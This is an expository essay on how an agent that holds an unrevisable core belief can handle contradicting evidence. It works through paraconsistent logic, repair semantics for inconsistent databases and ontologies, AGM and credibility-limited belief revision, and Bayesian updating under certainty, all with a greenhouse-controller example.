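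The controller also cannot use modus ponens on statements about its fans, even if nothing contradicts them, because a valid argument has to work in every row of the table. LP does keep every formula that is always true in classical logic. *Logic of paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this includes the formula that expresses explosion, but that LP does not allow explosion as a rule of deduction.

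Beall (2013), in *Free of Detachment*, tries to answer a common objection to such theories, that theoretical work depends on modus ponens. The objection has some force here, since a controller that cannot apply its own rules is little better off than one that can prove anything. Diderik Batens and other logicians in Belgium developed adaptive logics, which recover much of what LP loses. A reasoner using an adaptive logic assumes that each statement is free of contradiction until it finds otherwise, and withdraws any conclusion that relied on a statement it later finds contradictory. The controller could then conclude by elimination that the west fan is broken, since one of the two fans is broken and the east fan works. It would withdraw its "proof" that the vents are open, because that proof relied on contradictory statements about the air temperature.

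The logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that collects information from several sources, some of which are bound to disagree. For such a machine, "both" can mean that it has information for a statement and information against it, without implying that the world contains a contradiction. A fourth value, "neither", can mean that it has no information about the statement. A controller working this way would not reject any information or identify any instrument as faulty, but the owner could later see from its records that something was wrong.

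That seems an advantage over explaining the reading away. But the controller's beliefs would then be inconsistent, and so incoherent in the sense used so far. Paraconsistent logicians accept a weaker standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes a theory that contains a contradiction, which may deserve repair or further study, from one that has become absurd. A contradiction can also look reasonable. An author may have checked every claim in her book and believe each one, yet also believe that a book of that length must contain a mistake. She can tolerate this inconsistency because she rarely has to act on all her claims at once. The controller, however, has to decide whether to turn on the heating, and under LP it has a reason to do so and a reason not to.

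### The repairs of a contradictory set

Instead of changing the rules of inference, the controller can keep classical logic and apply it only to consistent parts of its beliefs. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a version of this in 1970. They looked at the maximal consistent subsets of a set of premises, meaning consistent subsets to which one can add no further premise without causing a contradiction. If some of the premises are fixed, the subsets that keep them are the repairs. Suppose the controller has also heard from a gardener. Its fixed statements are:

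- The air never falls below 10 °C.
- A working thermometer displays the air temperature, and a reliable gardener tells the truth.
- A thermometer that works, or that displays any figure, has power.

It may give up any of the following:

- The thermometer works.
- The display shows 4.
- The gardener is reliable.
- The gardener says the air is below 10 °C.
- The vent is open.

Given the fixed statements, the first two of these cannot both be true, and nor can the two about the gardener. Nothing contradicts the statement about the vent. Each repair therefore keeps the vent and one statement from each pair, which makes four repairs:

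| Repair | Thermometer | Gardener | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works, so the display does not show 4 | reliable, so did not say it was cold | open |
| 2 | works, so the display does not show 4 | said it was cold, so is unreliable | open |
| 3 | shows 4, so is faulty | reliable, so did not say it was cold | open |
| 4 | shows 4, so is faulty | said it was cold, so is unreliable | open |

Three conclusions hold in all four repairs: the air is at 10 °C or above, the vent is open, and the thermometer has power. "The thermometer is faulty" holds in only two. A controller that believes only what holds in every repair would therefore not conclude that the thermometer is faulty, only that either it is faulty or the display does not show 4.

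It would also lose conclusions unrelated to tonight's cold. Suppose the display showed 31 at noon. Every repair keeps this reading because no statement contradicts it. But the conclusion that the air was then at 31 °C also requires the thermometer to work, so it doesn't follow in repairs 3 and 4.

The controller needs a further preference to reach repair 4, in which both sources are at fault. It must prefer keeping what it received to keeping its trust in the source. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* describes database research on preferences of this kind. If the controller prefers "the display shows 4" to "the thermometer works", and prefers what the gardener said to the gardener's reliability, only repair 4 remains. Explaining away thus means choosing one repair by a preference that does not come from the contradiction.

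If the core belief were not fixed, a fifth repair would be to give it up and keep the other five statements. Some researchers accept only the repairs that make the fewest changes, and they would choose the fifth because it removes one statement instead of two. If ten independent sources reported cold, keeping the core belief would mean giving up at least ten statements, while dropping it would still mean giving up one. Counting statements is a crude guide, since ten thermometers on one failing power supply can all be wrong together, but it gives some idea of how much else an agent gives up to protect a single belief.

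### Databases and their constraints

Database designers met the same problem in practice. A database usually has integrity constraints, rules that its records must obey, such as that no two suppliers share a number. Records can break these rules when someone merges two databases or makes a typing error. In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999) defined an answer to a query as consistent if it holds in every repaired version of the database. They also gave a method for computing such answers and proved it correct for some kinds of constraints and queries.

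In Wijsen's example, a table lists supplier S1 with status 20 and supplier S2 twice, with status 10 and status 15. Deleting either S2 row repairs the table. "S2 has status 10" is not a consistent answer, because it holds in only one of the two repairs. But S2 has a lower status than S1 in both, so a user can rely on that without knowing which row is wrong.

*Database Repairs and Analytic Tableaux* gives another example, closer to the greenhouse. A constraint allows only one company to supply a certain class of goods, but the records show that a second company supplied an item and that the item belongs to that class. One repair deletes the record of the delivery, as the controller might decide that the display never showed 4. The other keeps that record and deletes the item's classification, as the controller might accept that the display showed 4 but stop trusting the thermometer.

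Repairs can also add records. Suppose a fixed rule requires an entry in the fault log for every reading below 10, the display shows 4, and the log is empty. The controller can restore consistency by deleting the reading or by adding a fault that nobody has observed. Wijsen notes that adding records makes sense where inconsistencies are more likely to come from missing records than from wrong ones. It seems less suitable for a fault log, which is meant to record faults that somebody has found.

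New information can also remove consistent answers, as *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* observes. Before the gardener reported cold, "the gardener is reliable" held in every repair of the controller's beliefs. Afterwards, it held in only two of the four repairs.

### Ontologies with fixed axioms

An ontology, in computer science, is a set of general statements that software uses to interpret data, such as "every driver is a team member". In *Inconsistency-tolerant Semantics for Description Logics*, Lembo, Lenzerini and colleagues studied ontologies whose general statements, or axioms, are consistent and stay fixed, while the data may contradict them. Bienvenu and Bourgaux explain that people usually make this assumption because somebody has presumably checked the axioms carefully, while the data are extensive and change often, so errors are likely. This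 is a good reason to keep the axioms of a well-tested ontology fixed, but it applies to the controller's core belief only if somebody has checked that too.

Lembo and colleagues describe a motor-racing team. Under their axioms, drivers and mechanics are team members, no driver is a mechanic, anyone who drives something is a driver, anything driven is a car, and each driver drives at most one car. In the data, Felipe is a driver, a mechanic and a team member, and he drives the Ferrari. There are two repairs. One drops the claim that he is a mechanic. The other drops the claims that he is a driver and that he drives the Ferrari, because driving it would make him a driver. He is a team member in both repairs.

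The usual way to answer questions from such data is AR semantics, short for "ABox repair", where the ABox is the data. It accepts the conclusions that follow in every repair. A more cautious method, IAR semantics, draws conclusions only from the data that all the repairs share. If the data contain only "Felipe drives the Ferrari" and "Felipe drives the McLaren", each repair keeps one of these claims, and he is a driver either way, so AR accepts that he is a driver. The repairs share no data, so IAR accepts nothing about him. In the greenhouse, "the thermometer has power" is a conclusion of AR but not of IAR, because it follows from the thermometer's working in half the repairs and from the figure on the display in the other half.

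A third method, brave semantics, accepts whatever follows in at least one repair. According to *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020), AR accepts everything that IAR accepts, and brave semantics accepts everything that AR accepts. Bienvenu and Bourgaux compare the three methods on a larger staff list in which Sam holds three incompatible posts and Kim holds two. Julie is listed as a fellow, but another entry lists her as something that the course CSC343 teaches, which would make her a course. The list has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 repairs. For a query about who belongs to the faculty, IAR returns only Alex, whose records contain no conflict. AR adds Sam and Kim, because all their possible posts are faculty posts. Brave semantics also adds Julie.

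Bienvenu and Bourgaux prove that the answers AR gives are all consistent with one another, as are those IAR gives. A consistent set of data supports each brave answer, but brave answers can contradict one another, as when they include both that Sam is a professor and that Sam is a lecturer. A controller using brave semantics would accept both that its thermometer works and that it is faulty. It could not use this contradiction to prove that the vents are shut, because no single repair contains both claims.

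AR can also lose harmless information. The repair that makes Felipe a mechanic drops the record of him driving the Ferrari, which is the only evidence that the Ferrari is a car. AR therefore does not accept that the Ferrari is a car, although nothing in the data contradicts it. If somebody had entered "the Ferrari is a car" as a separate record, it would have survived. Lembo and colleagues proposed a variant that first adds whatever follows from consistent parts of the data and then makes the repairs, so that such conclusions survive whether or not somebody entered them separately.

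### How hard the answers are to compute

If each conflict is between two statements and is independent of the others, the number of repairs doubles with each conflict. Two conflicts give four repairs, and twenty give more than a million. To show that a conclusion does not follow under AR, one needs only a single repair in which it fails. Such a repair is quick to check, but finding it may take a very long search. Lembo and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single fact follows under AR is coNP-complete, even for one of the simplest ontology languages. This means that it is as hard as any problem whose "no" answers are quick to check, and no known method is fast in every case.

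Their proof translates logic puzzles into data. A solution to a puzzle is a choice of true or false for each variable in a formula that satisfies every clause. They built the data so that a certain fact follows in every repair exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for AR would also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. The result corrected an earlier paper, co-written by two of them, that had claimed the problem was easy.

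IAR takes much less computation than AR in the languages Lembo and colleagues studied, because any conflict involves at most two records. A program can delete every record that contradicts the axioms on its own, then check the remaining records in pairs and delete both members of any pair that conflicts. For 1,000 records this takes at most 499,500 checks. Lembo and colleagues compare the method to a rule from earlier work on belief change, "when you are in doubt throw it out". *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a survey, explains that researchers introduced approximations such as IAR because AR takes so much computation. Brave semantics can also take little computation, though *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) reports that this depends on the language.

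Databases raise similar computational difficulties. Wijsen reports that finding consistent answers is coNP-complete even for ordinary rules such as unique supplier numbers, and that for some more general constraints no program can always find them. He adds that such a result shows only that some questions are hard. Many useful questions may be easy, and a database can answer some of them with a single ordinary query. With only two conflicts and five doubtful statements, the controller could list every repair.

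### Why a repair always exists, and may still be false

It is easy to prove that an agent can keep its core belief and stay consistent whenever its fixed statements are consistent with one another. It can start with the fixed statements and go through the others one at a time, adding each one that causes no contradiction and leaving out each one that does. The statements it has kept at the end form a repair. If the controller also held as fixed that the greenhouse drops to 5 °C every January, its fixed statements would contradict one another, and it would have no repair, however much of its data it discarded.

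The proof doesn't limit what the agent can leave out. A controller that rejected the readings of a thousand accurate thermometers would have no information about the temperature beyond its core belief.

It also does not identify the true repair. Bienvenu and Bourgaux say that nobody can tell which repair is correct without further information, which is why AR takes all of them into account. They think it is reasonable to assume that one of the repairs reflects the correct part of the data, as long as most of the data are right. Even then, deleting records does not always recover the truth. The entry in which a course teaches Julie looks as if someone typed the two names in the wrong order. If so, Julie teaches the course, but that fact is not in any of the twelve repairs.

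AR also depends on the fixed statements being true. If the greenhouse is at 4 °C, both sources are sound and the vent is open, then the five statements the controller can give up are all true. Every repair still discards two of them and keeps the false core belief, so AR accepts that belief.

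## Formal rules for refusing new information

Repairs deal with statements that already conflict. The theory of belief change starts with an agent whose beliefs are consistent and who receives one new statement. Its standard version, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. An AGM agent accepts every new statement, which an agent with a core belief cannot always do. Logicians have since written other rules for agents that refuse some new statements.

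### The AGM theory

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of statements, *K*, that contains everything that follows from it. No real agent draws every conclusion, so Levi suggested reading *K* as what the agent is committed to believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways in which *K* can change:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the statement *p* and whatever now follows, and removes nothing.
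- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, *K* \* *p*, adds *p* and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

To revise by *p*, the agent first contracts by "not *p*" and then expands by *p*. When a controller learns that the vent is shut, it drops the belief that the vent is open and then adds the belief that it is shut.

AGM revision obeys six basic postulates:

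- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set contains *p*.
- Inclusion: it contains only what follows from the old beliefs and *p* together.
- Vacuity: if *p* is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds *p* with its consequences.
- Consistency: the new set is consistent unless *p* is itself a contradiction.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent statements have the same effect.

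These six rules still allow an agent to throw away all its beliefs whenever one of them turns out wrong, keeping only the new statement and its consequences. Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank their beliefs by "entrenchment", meaning roughly how useful each is in inquiry, and give up the least entrenched first. They would then usually keep a law of nature and drop a single observation. But his ranking reserves the top for logical truths, so any belief about the world can still be given up.

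### Why a core belief conflicts with success

Let *c* be the core belief and *p* a statement that implies "not *c*", such as "the air is at 4 °C". Suppose the agent wants a new belief set that

1. contains *p*,
2. contains *c*, and
3. is consistent.

No such set exists. A set that contains *p* also contains "not *c*" by closure. It must also contain *c* to meet the second requirement, so it contains a contradiction and fails the third. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its new beliefs, so the result holds for any method of choosing them.

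The agent can meet any two of the requirements. Under AGM revision, it accepts *p*, stays consistent and gives up *c*. Under expansion, it accepts *p* and keeps *c*, but its beliefs then include every statement, because it reasons classically. If it refuses *p*, it keeps *c* and stays consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls success the most controversial of the six postulates, partly because an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (Bonanno 2019) gives the example of a 2016 web story claiming that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump.

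Whether an agent has to refuse new information depends largely on which statement it is asked to accept. The controller can accept "the display shows 4" and conclude that the thermometer is wrong without breaking the success postulate. Explaining away the reading in this way is ordinary AGM revision by an agent whose belief in a 10 °C floor is more entrenched than its trust in instruments. The controller has to refuse a statement only when it contradicts the floor and there is no other belief the controller could give up instead, as with "the air is at 4 °C". If the controller stored only reports, such as "the gardener said it was cold", its designer would rarely need a rule for refusing information.

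### Rules that refuse some statements

Makinson proposed one of the best-known rules for refusing new information in *Screened Revision* (1997; abstract on PhilArchive). He splits revision into two steps. A "pre-processor" decides whether to revise at all, and if so, a second operation revises while protecting certain beliefs. The agent has a list of potential core beliefs, and the ones it currently holds are its actual core. If a new statement is consistent with the actual core, the agent accepts it and may drop any belief outside the core to stay consistent. Otherwise the agent's beliefs don't change.

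A belief on the list is not protected until the agent holds it. Suppose the controller's list includes the belief that the air never falls below 10 °C, but the controller holds no belief about the temperature yet. If it is told that the air is at 4 °C, it accepts this. If it is later told that the air never falls below 10 °C, it accepts that too, drops the belief that the air is at 4 °C, and from then on refuses any claim that the air is below 10 °C. The order of the two claims doesn't change the final result, because the controller can acquire a core belief but never lose one.

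Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, start from a more general rule. The agent has a set *C* of credible statements:

*K* ∘ *p* = *K* \* *p* if *p* is in *C*, and *K* otherwise.

They then consider what conditions *C* should meet. Three of their conditions are that whatever follows from a credible statement is credible, that "*p* or *q*" is credible only if at least one of *p* and *q* is, and that no contradiction is credible. They reject the stronger condition that whatever follows from several credible statements together must be credible, since an agent can find "the vent is open" and "the vent is shut" each credible, but not the two together.

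Hansson and colleagues prove that an agent whose credible statements meet the three conditions behaves exactly like an agent with a set of core beliefs. That set contains every statement whose denial is not credible. So a programmer who makes the controller discard all claims of temperatures below 10 °C has in effect given it a core belief, even without writing one down. The controller need not hold the belief. Hansson and colleagues separately treat the case where it does, which they call an "endorsed" core.

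A controller that refuses every direct denial of the floor can still end up dropping the floor. "The display shows 4" may well be credible, so the controller revises by it, and the six AGM postulates allow it to drop the floor instead of its trust in the thermometer. Makinson's second step prevents this. Hansson and colleagues also prevent it by adding a postulate called strong regularity, which requires the agent's new beliefs to include every statement whose denial is not credible.

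Once an agent can refuse new information, some other AGM rules also need changing. Hansson and colleagues imagine someone who refuses to believe that a dinosaur is alive in Australia, and has no view on whether a species of tree from the dinosaurs' time still grows there. This person hears the two claims joined by "and" and refuses to believe the combined statement. An AGM postulate about joined statements would require them to believe the claim about the tree. Since they accept a statement whole or not at all, they would have to believe in the dinosaur too. The remedy is to apply that postulate only after statements that the agent accepts.

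Selective revision lets the agent accept part of a message. A function *f* weakens the message *p*, and the agent revises its beliefs *K* by the result: *K* ∘ *p* = *K* \* *f*(*p*). This is sensible as long as *f* keeps the right part, but the rule doesn't specify which part that is.

### Dropping a belief without accepting its denial

Bonanno adds a middle category. His example is a detective with three suspects, Ann, Bob and Carla, who has come to believe that Ann is innocent because of her impeccable past. New evidence then points to Ann. The detective may not be ready to believe that she did it, but stops believing that she didn't. Bonanno calls such information "allowable", and his rule, filtered revision, has three cases:

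- If *p* is credible, the agent moves to *K* \* *p*.
- If *p* is allowable, it keeps only the beliefs that are in both *K* and *K* \* *p*.
- If *p* is rejected, it keeps *K*.

In the allowable case, the agent gives up "not *p*" without coming to believe *p*, so *K* \* *p* contains neither. In *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023) study the same rule, which they call two-level credibility-limited revision, and report that two papers proposed it independently.

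The middle case is a contraction, so a long-running dispute about contraction applies to it. Under AGM's "recovery" postulate, an agent who drops a belief and then regains it also regains everything lost along with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then tells them that she had a child. Under recovery, they would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, even though their only evidence for that is the novel.

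An agent cannot use the middle case for denials of its core belief, but it can use that case for its auxiliary beliefs. If a visitor says the thermometer looks old and may be wrong, the controller can stop trusting it without concluding that it is faulty.

### One message under each rule

Suppose the controller believes that the air never falls below 10 °C and that the thermometer works, but has no belief about whether the vent is open. It then receives the message "the vent is open and the air is at 4 °C".

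| Rule | Air never below 10 °C | Thermometer works | Vent is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | believes and denies | believes and denies | believes and denies |
| AGM revision | denies | believes | believes |
| Screened revision, floor in the core | believes | believes | no view |
| Credibility-limited revision, message not credible | believes | believes | no view |
| Filtered or two-level revision, message allowable | no view | believes | no view |
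| Selective revision, accepting only the part about the vent | believes | believes | believes |

(The rows for AGM and filtered revision assume that the agent keeps its trust in the thermometer, which the postulates permit but do not require.)

Screened and credibility-limited revision protect the floor but discard the information about the vent. That loss could be serious, because an open vent may be causing the cold, and a controller with that information could shut it.

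### Ranking possible worlds

Logicians often represent these rules with possible worlds, where a world is a complete description that makes every statement either true or false. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers most plausible. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that AGM revision, with its two supplementary postulates, is equivalent to ranking the worlds by plausibility. When the agent receives a new statement, it comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where that statement is true.

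Take three worlds for the greenhouse, with the most plausible first:

- Rank 0: the air is warm, the thermometer works, and the display shows 10 or more.
- Rank 1: the air is warm, the thermometer is faulty, and the display shows 4.
- Rank 2: the air is at 4 °C, the thermometer works, and the display shows 4.

If the controller learns that the display shows 4, it moves to rank 1, concludes that the thermometer is faulty and keeps its belief in the floor. If it learns both that the display shows 4 and that the thermometer works, only rank 2 is left, and it gives up that belief.

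For a controller with a core belief, the cold world has no rank. Hansson and colleagues proved that leaving worlds out in this way is equivalent to having a set of core beliefs. The controller still moves to rank 1 when it learns that the display shows 4. But if it receives a single statement that the display shows 4 and the thermometer works, it refuses the statement because it has no world to move to. In the two-level version, some worlds are near enough to move to, others are only near enough to raise a doubt, and the rest are excluded.

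The result changes if the two facts arrive separately. The controller first accepts that the display shows 4 and concludes that the thermometer is faulty. An engineer then tells it that the thermometer works. The controller accepts this because it is consistent with the floor. But in every world the controller still considers possible, a working thermometer shows at least 10, so it concludes that the display never showed 4. If it is told about the display again, it concludes again that the thermometer is faulty. It accepts every report and its beliefs are consistent at every stage, but it could alternate between these two conclusions indefinitely.

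### Statements that need an explanation

If anything implied by a credible statement must also be credible, then an agent that would accept a claim together with an explanation must accept the claim alone. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, think this condition is too strict. You may well refuse to believe someone who says that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, but you may believe both claims if they add that the King visited a local school.

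To allow for this, Booth and Varzinczak give each world two numbers, a lower rank and an upper rank. They take the idea from the theory of choice in economics, where such orderings, called biorders, can leave a chooser with nothing to choose. When a statement arrives, the agent looks at the worlds in which it is true and finds the smallest upper rank among them. It can move to any of those worlds whose lower rank is no greater than that number. Here is a version for the greenhouse:

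| World | Lower rank | Upper rank |
|---|---|---|
| Roof on, air warm | 0 | 0 |
| Roof gone, air warm | 1 | 1 |
| Roof gone, air at 4 °C | 2 | 2 |
| Roof on, air at 4 °C | 3 | 1 |

Booth and Varzinczak call the last world "dissonant" because its upper rank is below its lower rank. The agent can never move to a dissonant world, but such a world can stop it from moving to others. "The air is at 4 °C" is true in the last two worlds, whose smallest upper rank is 1. Both have lower ranks above 1, so the agent cannot move to either and refuses the statement. "The air is at 4 °C and the roof is gone" is true only in the third world, where both ranks are 2, so the agent accepts it.

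A statement that leaves the agent with no world is "destabilising". If no addition could make it acceptable, it is "irreconcilable", as "the air is at 4 °C and the roof is on" is here. A fairly exact test for an unrevisable belief is therefore whether its denial is irreconcilable. Testing whether a controller's floor is unrevisable should include offering it explanations for the cold as well as repeating that it is cold. A controller that rejects the bare claim may still accept it when told that the roof is off.

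Nicolas Schwind had already questioned the strict condition in 2025. But in his system, if adding a detail makes a credible story incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. Booth and Varzinczak object with an example. Bob says he had lunch with the prime minister, which becomes believable once we hear that the prime minister was visiting Bob's institute. The story stops being believable when Bob adds that they also had dinner together, but arguably becomes believable again if they made the dinner plans over lunch.

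Under the general form of their rule, an agent may lose beliefs when told something it already believes, but they give a simple extra condition that prevents this. A larger gap is that they speak of putting an unexplained claim "on hold", while their formal rule just leaves the agent's beliefs as they were. If the controller refuses "the air is at 4 °C" and hears an hour later that the roof is gone, it revises its beliefs using only the news about the roof. In the table above, it would then believe that the roof is gone and the air is warm, so the explanation helps only if someone repeats the claim about the temperature.

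### What a refusal leaves behind

Under every rule so far that acts on a belief set, a refusal also has no effect on how the agent responds to later statements. Each rule takes only the current beliefs and one statement, and returns new beliefs. If the agent believes *K* and refuses *p*, its beliefs are still *K*, so the rule returns *K* again the next time *p* arrives, even after a hundred refusals.

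Filtered revision does only slightly better. The first report against Ann makes the detective stop believing she is innocent. Under Bonanno's rule, allowable information affects an agent only if the agent believes the opposite, so ninety-nine further reports change nothing as long as the detective keeps classifying them as merely allowable.

This makes little difference to a controller with an unrevisable floor, which would refuse the same claim the hundredth time anyway. It matters much more for a controller that should accept a claim after receiving it five times. Such a controller could store reports instead of claims. "The first thermometer shows 4" and "the second thermometer shows 4" are different statements, and it can accept both, so its beliefs change each time.

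Alternatively, the agent can have an epistemic state, as in work on repeated revision. This state includes the agent's beliefs and whatever else guides how it changes them, such as a ranking of worlds. Sauerwald uses a version of credibility-limited revision in which a refusal must leave the beliefs unchanged but may alter the rest of the state. For example, the state could include a count of refusals, so the agent could refuse four reports and accept the fifth.

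Sauerwald, Kern-Isberner and Beierle (2021), in *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope*, study how the set of statements an agent would accept, its "scope", changes over time. They set out several policies that an agent could follow:

- Failure conservatism: a refusal never shrinks the scope.
- Failure reticence: a refusal never widens it.
- Change of mind: after refusing a statement, the agent would accept it the next time.
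- Denial of contrary: after accepting a statement, the agent would refuse anything that contradicts it.

If an agent follows the first two rules together, refusals cannot alter its scope, so it learns as little from them as before. An agent with a core belief cannot follow change of mind, because the rule would require it to accept the second denial of that belief. Denial of contrary can turn an ordinary belief into something close to a core belief. Sauerwald and colleagues illustrate this with an agent who believes that a camel called Karl has one hump or two. The agent is told that Karl has two, accepts this, and then refuses to believe that he has none. If the agent also follows failure reticence, it will keep refusing at least until it hears something it accepts.

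They also describe "inherence-limited" agents, for whom the same worlds are available in every epistemic state. Once such an agent has revised its beliefs using those worlds, it can never accept a statement that is false in all of them. One of their examples is someone who denies that extraterrestrial life exists but is open to stories about it. She excludes only the world where extraterrestrial life exists and the story is not fiction, so when she accepts a report of extraterrestrial life, she takes it to be fiction.

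None of these rules depends on who made a claim. The controller receives "the air is at 4 °C" in the same form whether it came from a gardener or a passer-by. Refusing the claim leaves the controller's beliefs unchanged, so a refusal cannot lead it to believe that the gardener is unreliable. A richer epistemic state could represent graded trust in a source by lowering the gardener's standing without adding that belief. To form the belief, the controller has to accept that the gardener said it was cold and then explain why the gardener was wrong.

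## What certainty does to probabilistic learning

An agent with degrees of belief can trust a gardener slightly less after each doubtful report, or combine several weak reports into stronger evidence. But neither ability helps it revise a belief it holds with probability 1. If the greenhouse controller is certain that the air never falls below 10 °C, it can respond to readings of 4 °C only by trusting its thermometers and witnesses less.

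### Why probabilities of 0 and 1 never change

Bayes' rule gives the degree of belief that an agent should have in a hypothesis *H* after learning some evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* given *E*) = *P*(*E* given *H*) × *P*(*H*) ÷ *P*(*E*)

*P*(*H*) is the prior, the agent's degree of belief in *H* before the evidence, and the result is the posterior. The product in the numerator is the probability that *H* and *E* are both true.

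If the prior of *H* is 0, "*H* and *E*" also has probability 0, because it can't be more probable than *H*. Dividing 0 by any positive *P*(*E*) gives a posterior of 0. If the prior is 1, the denial of *H* starts at 0 and stays there, so *H* stays at 1. This holds however strong the evidence is and however often the agent applies the rule.

Statisticians therefore advise against assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except contradictions and logical truths. Dennis Lindley named this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

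### Two thermometers in the greenhouse

Suppose each thermometer works with probability 0.99, and thermometers fail independently. A working thermometer shows the air temperature. A broken one shows each of fifty values with equal probability, so it shows 4 °C with probability 0.02. If the core belief is false, the air tonight is 4 °C with probability 0.1 and otherwise warm.

Take a controller that is nearly certain of its core belief, at 0.999. One thermometer reads 4.

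- If the core belief is true, only a broken thermometer can show 4, and the probability of that is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.
- If it is false, a working thermometer may be showing the true temperature (0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099), or a broken one may show 4 by chance (0.0002). Together these make 0.0992.

Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.999 × 0.0002 = 0.0001998 and 0.001 × 0.0992 = 0.0000992. The first product is about 67% of their sum, so the probability of the core belief falls from 0.999 to about 0.67.

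Now a second thermometer also reads 4. If the core belief is true, both thermometers must be broken and happen to show 4, which has a probability of 0.0002², or one in 25 million. If the core belief is false, the probability of two such readings is about 0.098. The probability of the core belief therefore falls to 0.0004.

| Readings of 4 | Core belief, starting at 0.999 | First thermometer is broken | Core belief, starting at 1 | First thermometer is broken |
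|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 1 | 1 |

After the first reading, the nearly certain controller calculates that its thermometer is probably broken. After the second, it trusts that thermometer more than it did at the start. The certain controller concludes after the second reading that both thermometers are broken. Its prior for a cold night is 0, and multiplying that by the likelihood of the readings still gives 0, so any other possible explanation ends up more probable, however unlikely it was at first.

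The certain controller could detect that it had given these two readings a probability of only one in 25 million. But its updated probabilities don't reflect this, because dividing by *P*(*E*) rescales the probabilities of the remaining explanations so that they add up to 1.

### A fault the thermometers share

These results depend on the thermometers failing independently. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that a faulty power supply makes every thermometer show the same figure, with each of the fifty values equally likely. The nearly certain controller's probability for the core belief then falls to 0.69 after one reading of 4 and to 0.17 after two, compared with 0.0004 after two when failures are independent. After ten readings it is 0.18.

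The last eight readings don't count against the core belief, because a power fault explains ten matching readings as well as it explains two. They even support the belief slightly, because if the air were cold, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the ten thermometers was broken and showed a different figure. To make progress, the controller needs evidence that doesn't depend on the power supply, such as the gardener's report or frost on the leaves.

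Considering a shared fault also helps the certain controller, but only in choosing what to blame. After two readings of 4, it assigns probability 0.998 to a power supply fault, because one shared fault is much more likely than two separate ones. Suppose an electrician who misses such a fault one time in a hundred inspects the supply and reports that it is sound. The controller then assigns probability 0.83 to the electrician having missed the fault. It would need a better inspection to go back to blaming the two thermometers separately, and no inspection could make it consider cold air.

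### How much blame each belief takes

Philosophers of science use the same arithmetic on the Duhem-Quine problem, the question of which hypothesis to blame when a prediction fails. Strevens (2001), in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses*, argued that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he proposed another. He isolated a single effect of a failed prediction, which is to show that a core hypothesis *h* and an auxiliary hypothesis *a* are not both true. The new probability of *h* is then

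*P*(*h*) × [1 − *P*(*a* given *h*)] ÷ [1 − *P*(*a* given *h*) × *P*(*h*)]

The part before the division sign is the probability that *h* is true and *a* is false. The part after it is the probability that they are not both true. If *h* starts at 0.9 and *a* has probability 0.5 given *h*, the failed prediction lowers *h* only to 0.82. If *a* instead has probability 0.9 given *h*, *h* falls to 0.47. When *h* starts at 1, the two parts are equal, so *h* stays at 1 and the probability of the auxiliary *a* falls to 0. When both start at 1, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

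For one reading of 4 in the greenhouse, the formula gives 0.91 instead of 0.67. The formula's figure is higher because Strevens's method treats every remaining explanation as fitting the evidence equally well. A broken thermometer would show 4 only once in 50 times, so it explains the reading rather badly. Gershman (2018) reports in *How to never be wrong* that Strevens thought evidence rarely affects a hypothesis in ways his formula leaves out. The greenhouse example suggests that such cases are common, because competing explanations often give a reading different probabilities.

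Gershman, a psychologist, used Strevens's formula to argue that people can resist contrary evidence without being irrational. The core belief must have a strong prior, only a few auxiliary beliefs should be likely (which he calls sparsity), and each should predict the evidence almost with certainty (determinism). Determinism makes a large difference in the greenhouse. If a broken thermometer always sticks at 4, the nearly certain controller's probability for the core belief is 0.99 after one reading and about 0.50 after two. With the random fault, it was 0.0004 after two readings.

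Philosophers call an auxiliary hypothesis ad hoc if somebody adds it specifically to rescue a theory. On Gershman's account, an ad hoc hypothesis is one that was improbable beforehand but predicts the evidence well, and whether accepting it is reasonable depends on those two probabilities, not on the label. An agent therefore can't keep rescuing a theory by inventing auxiliaries, because each new one helps little unless it was reasonably probable beforehand. Conspiracy theories often have this problem. For example, Holocaust deniers who claim that Europe's missing Jews emigrated have to explain the immigration statistics, and if they call those false, they have to explain why somebody falsified them.

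An auxiliary hypothesis can meet these standards and still be false. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to discover Neptune, explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Other astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the discrepancy without an extra planet. Vulcan was still a reasonable guess, given how well Newton's theory had done and the success with Neptune.

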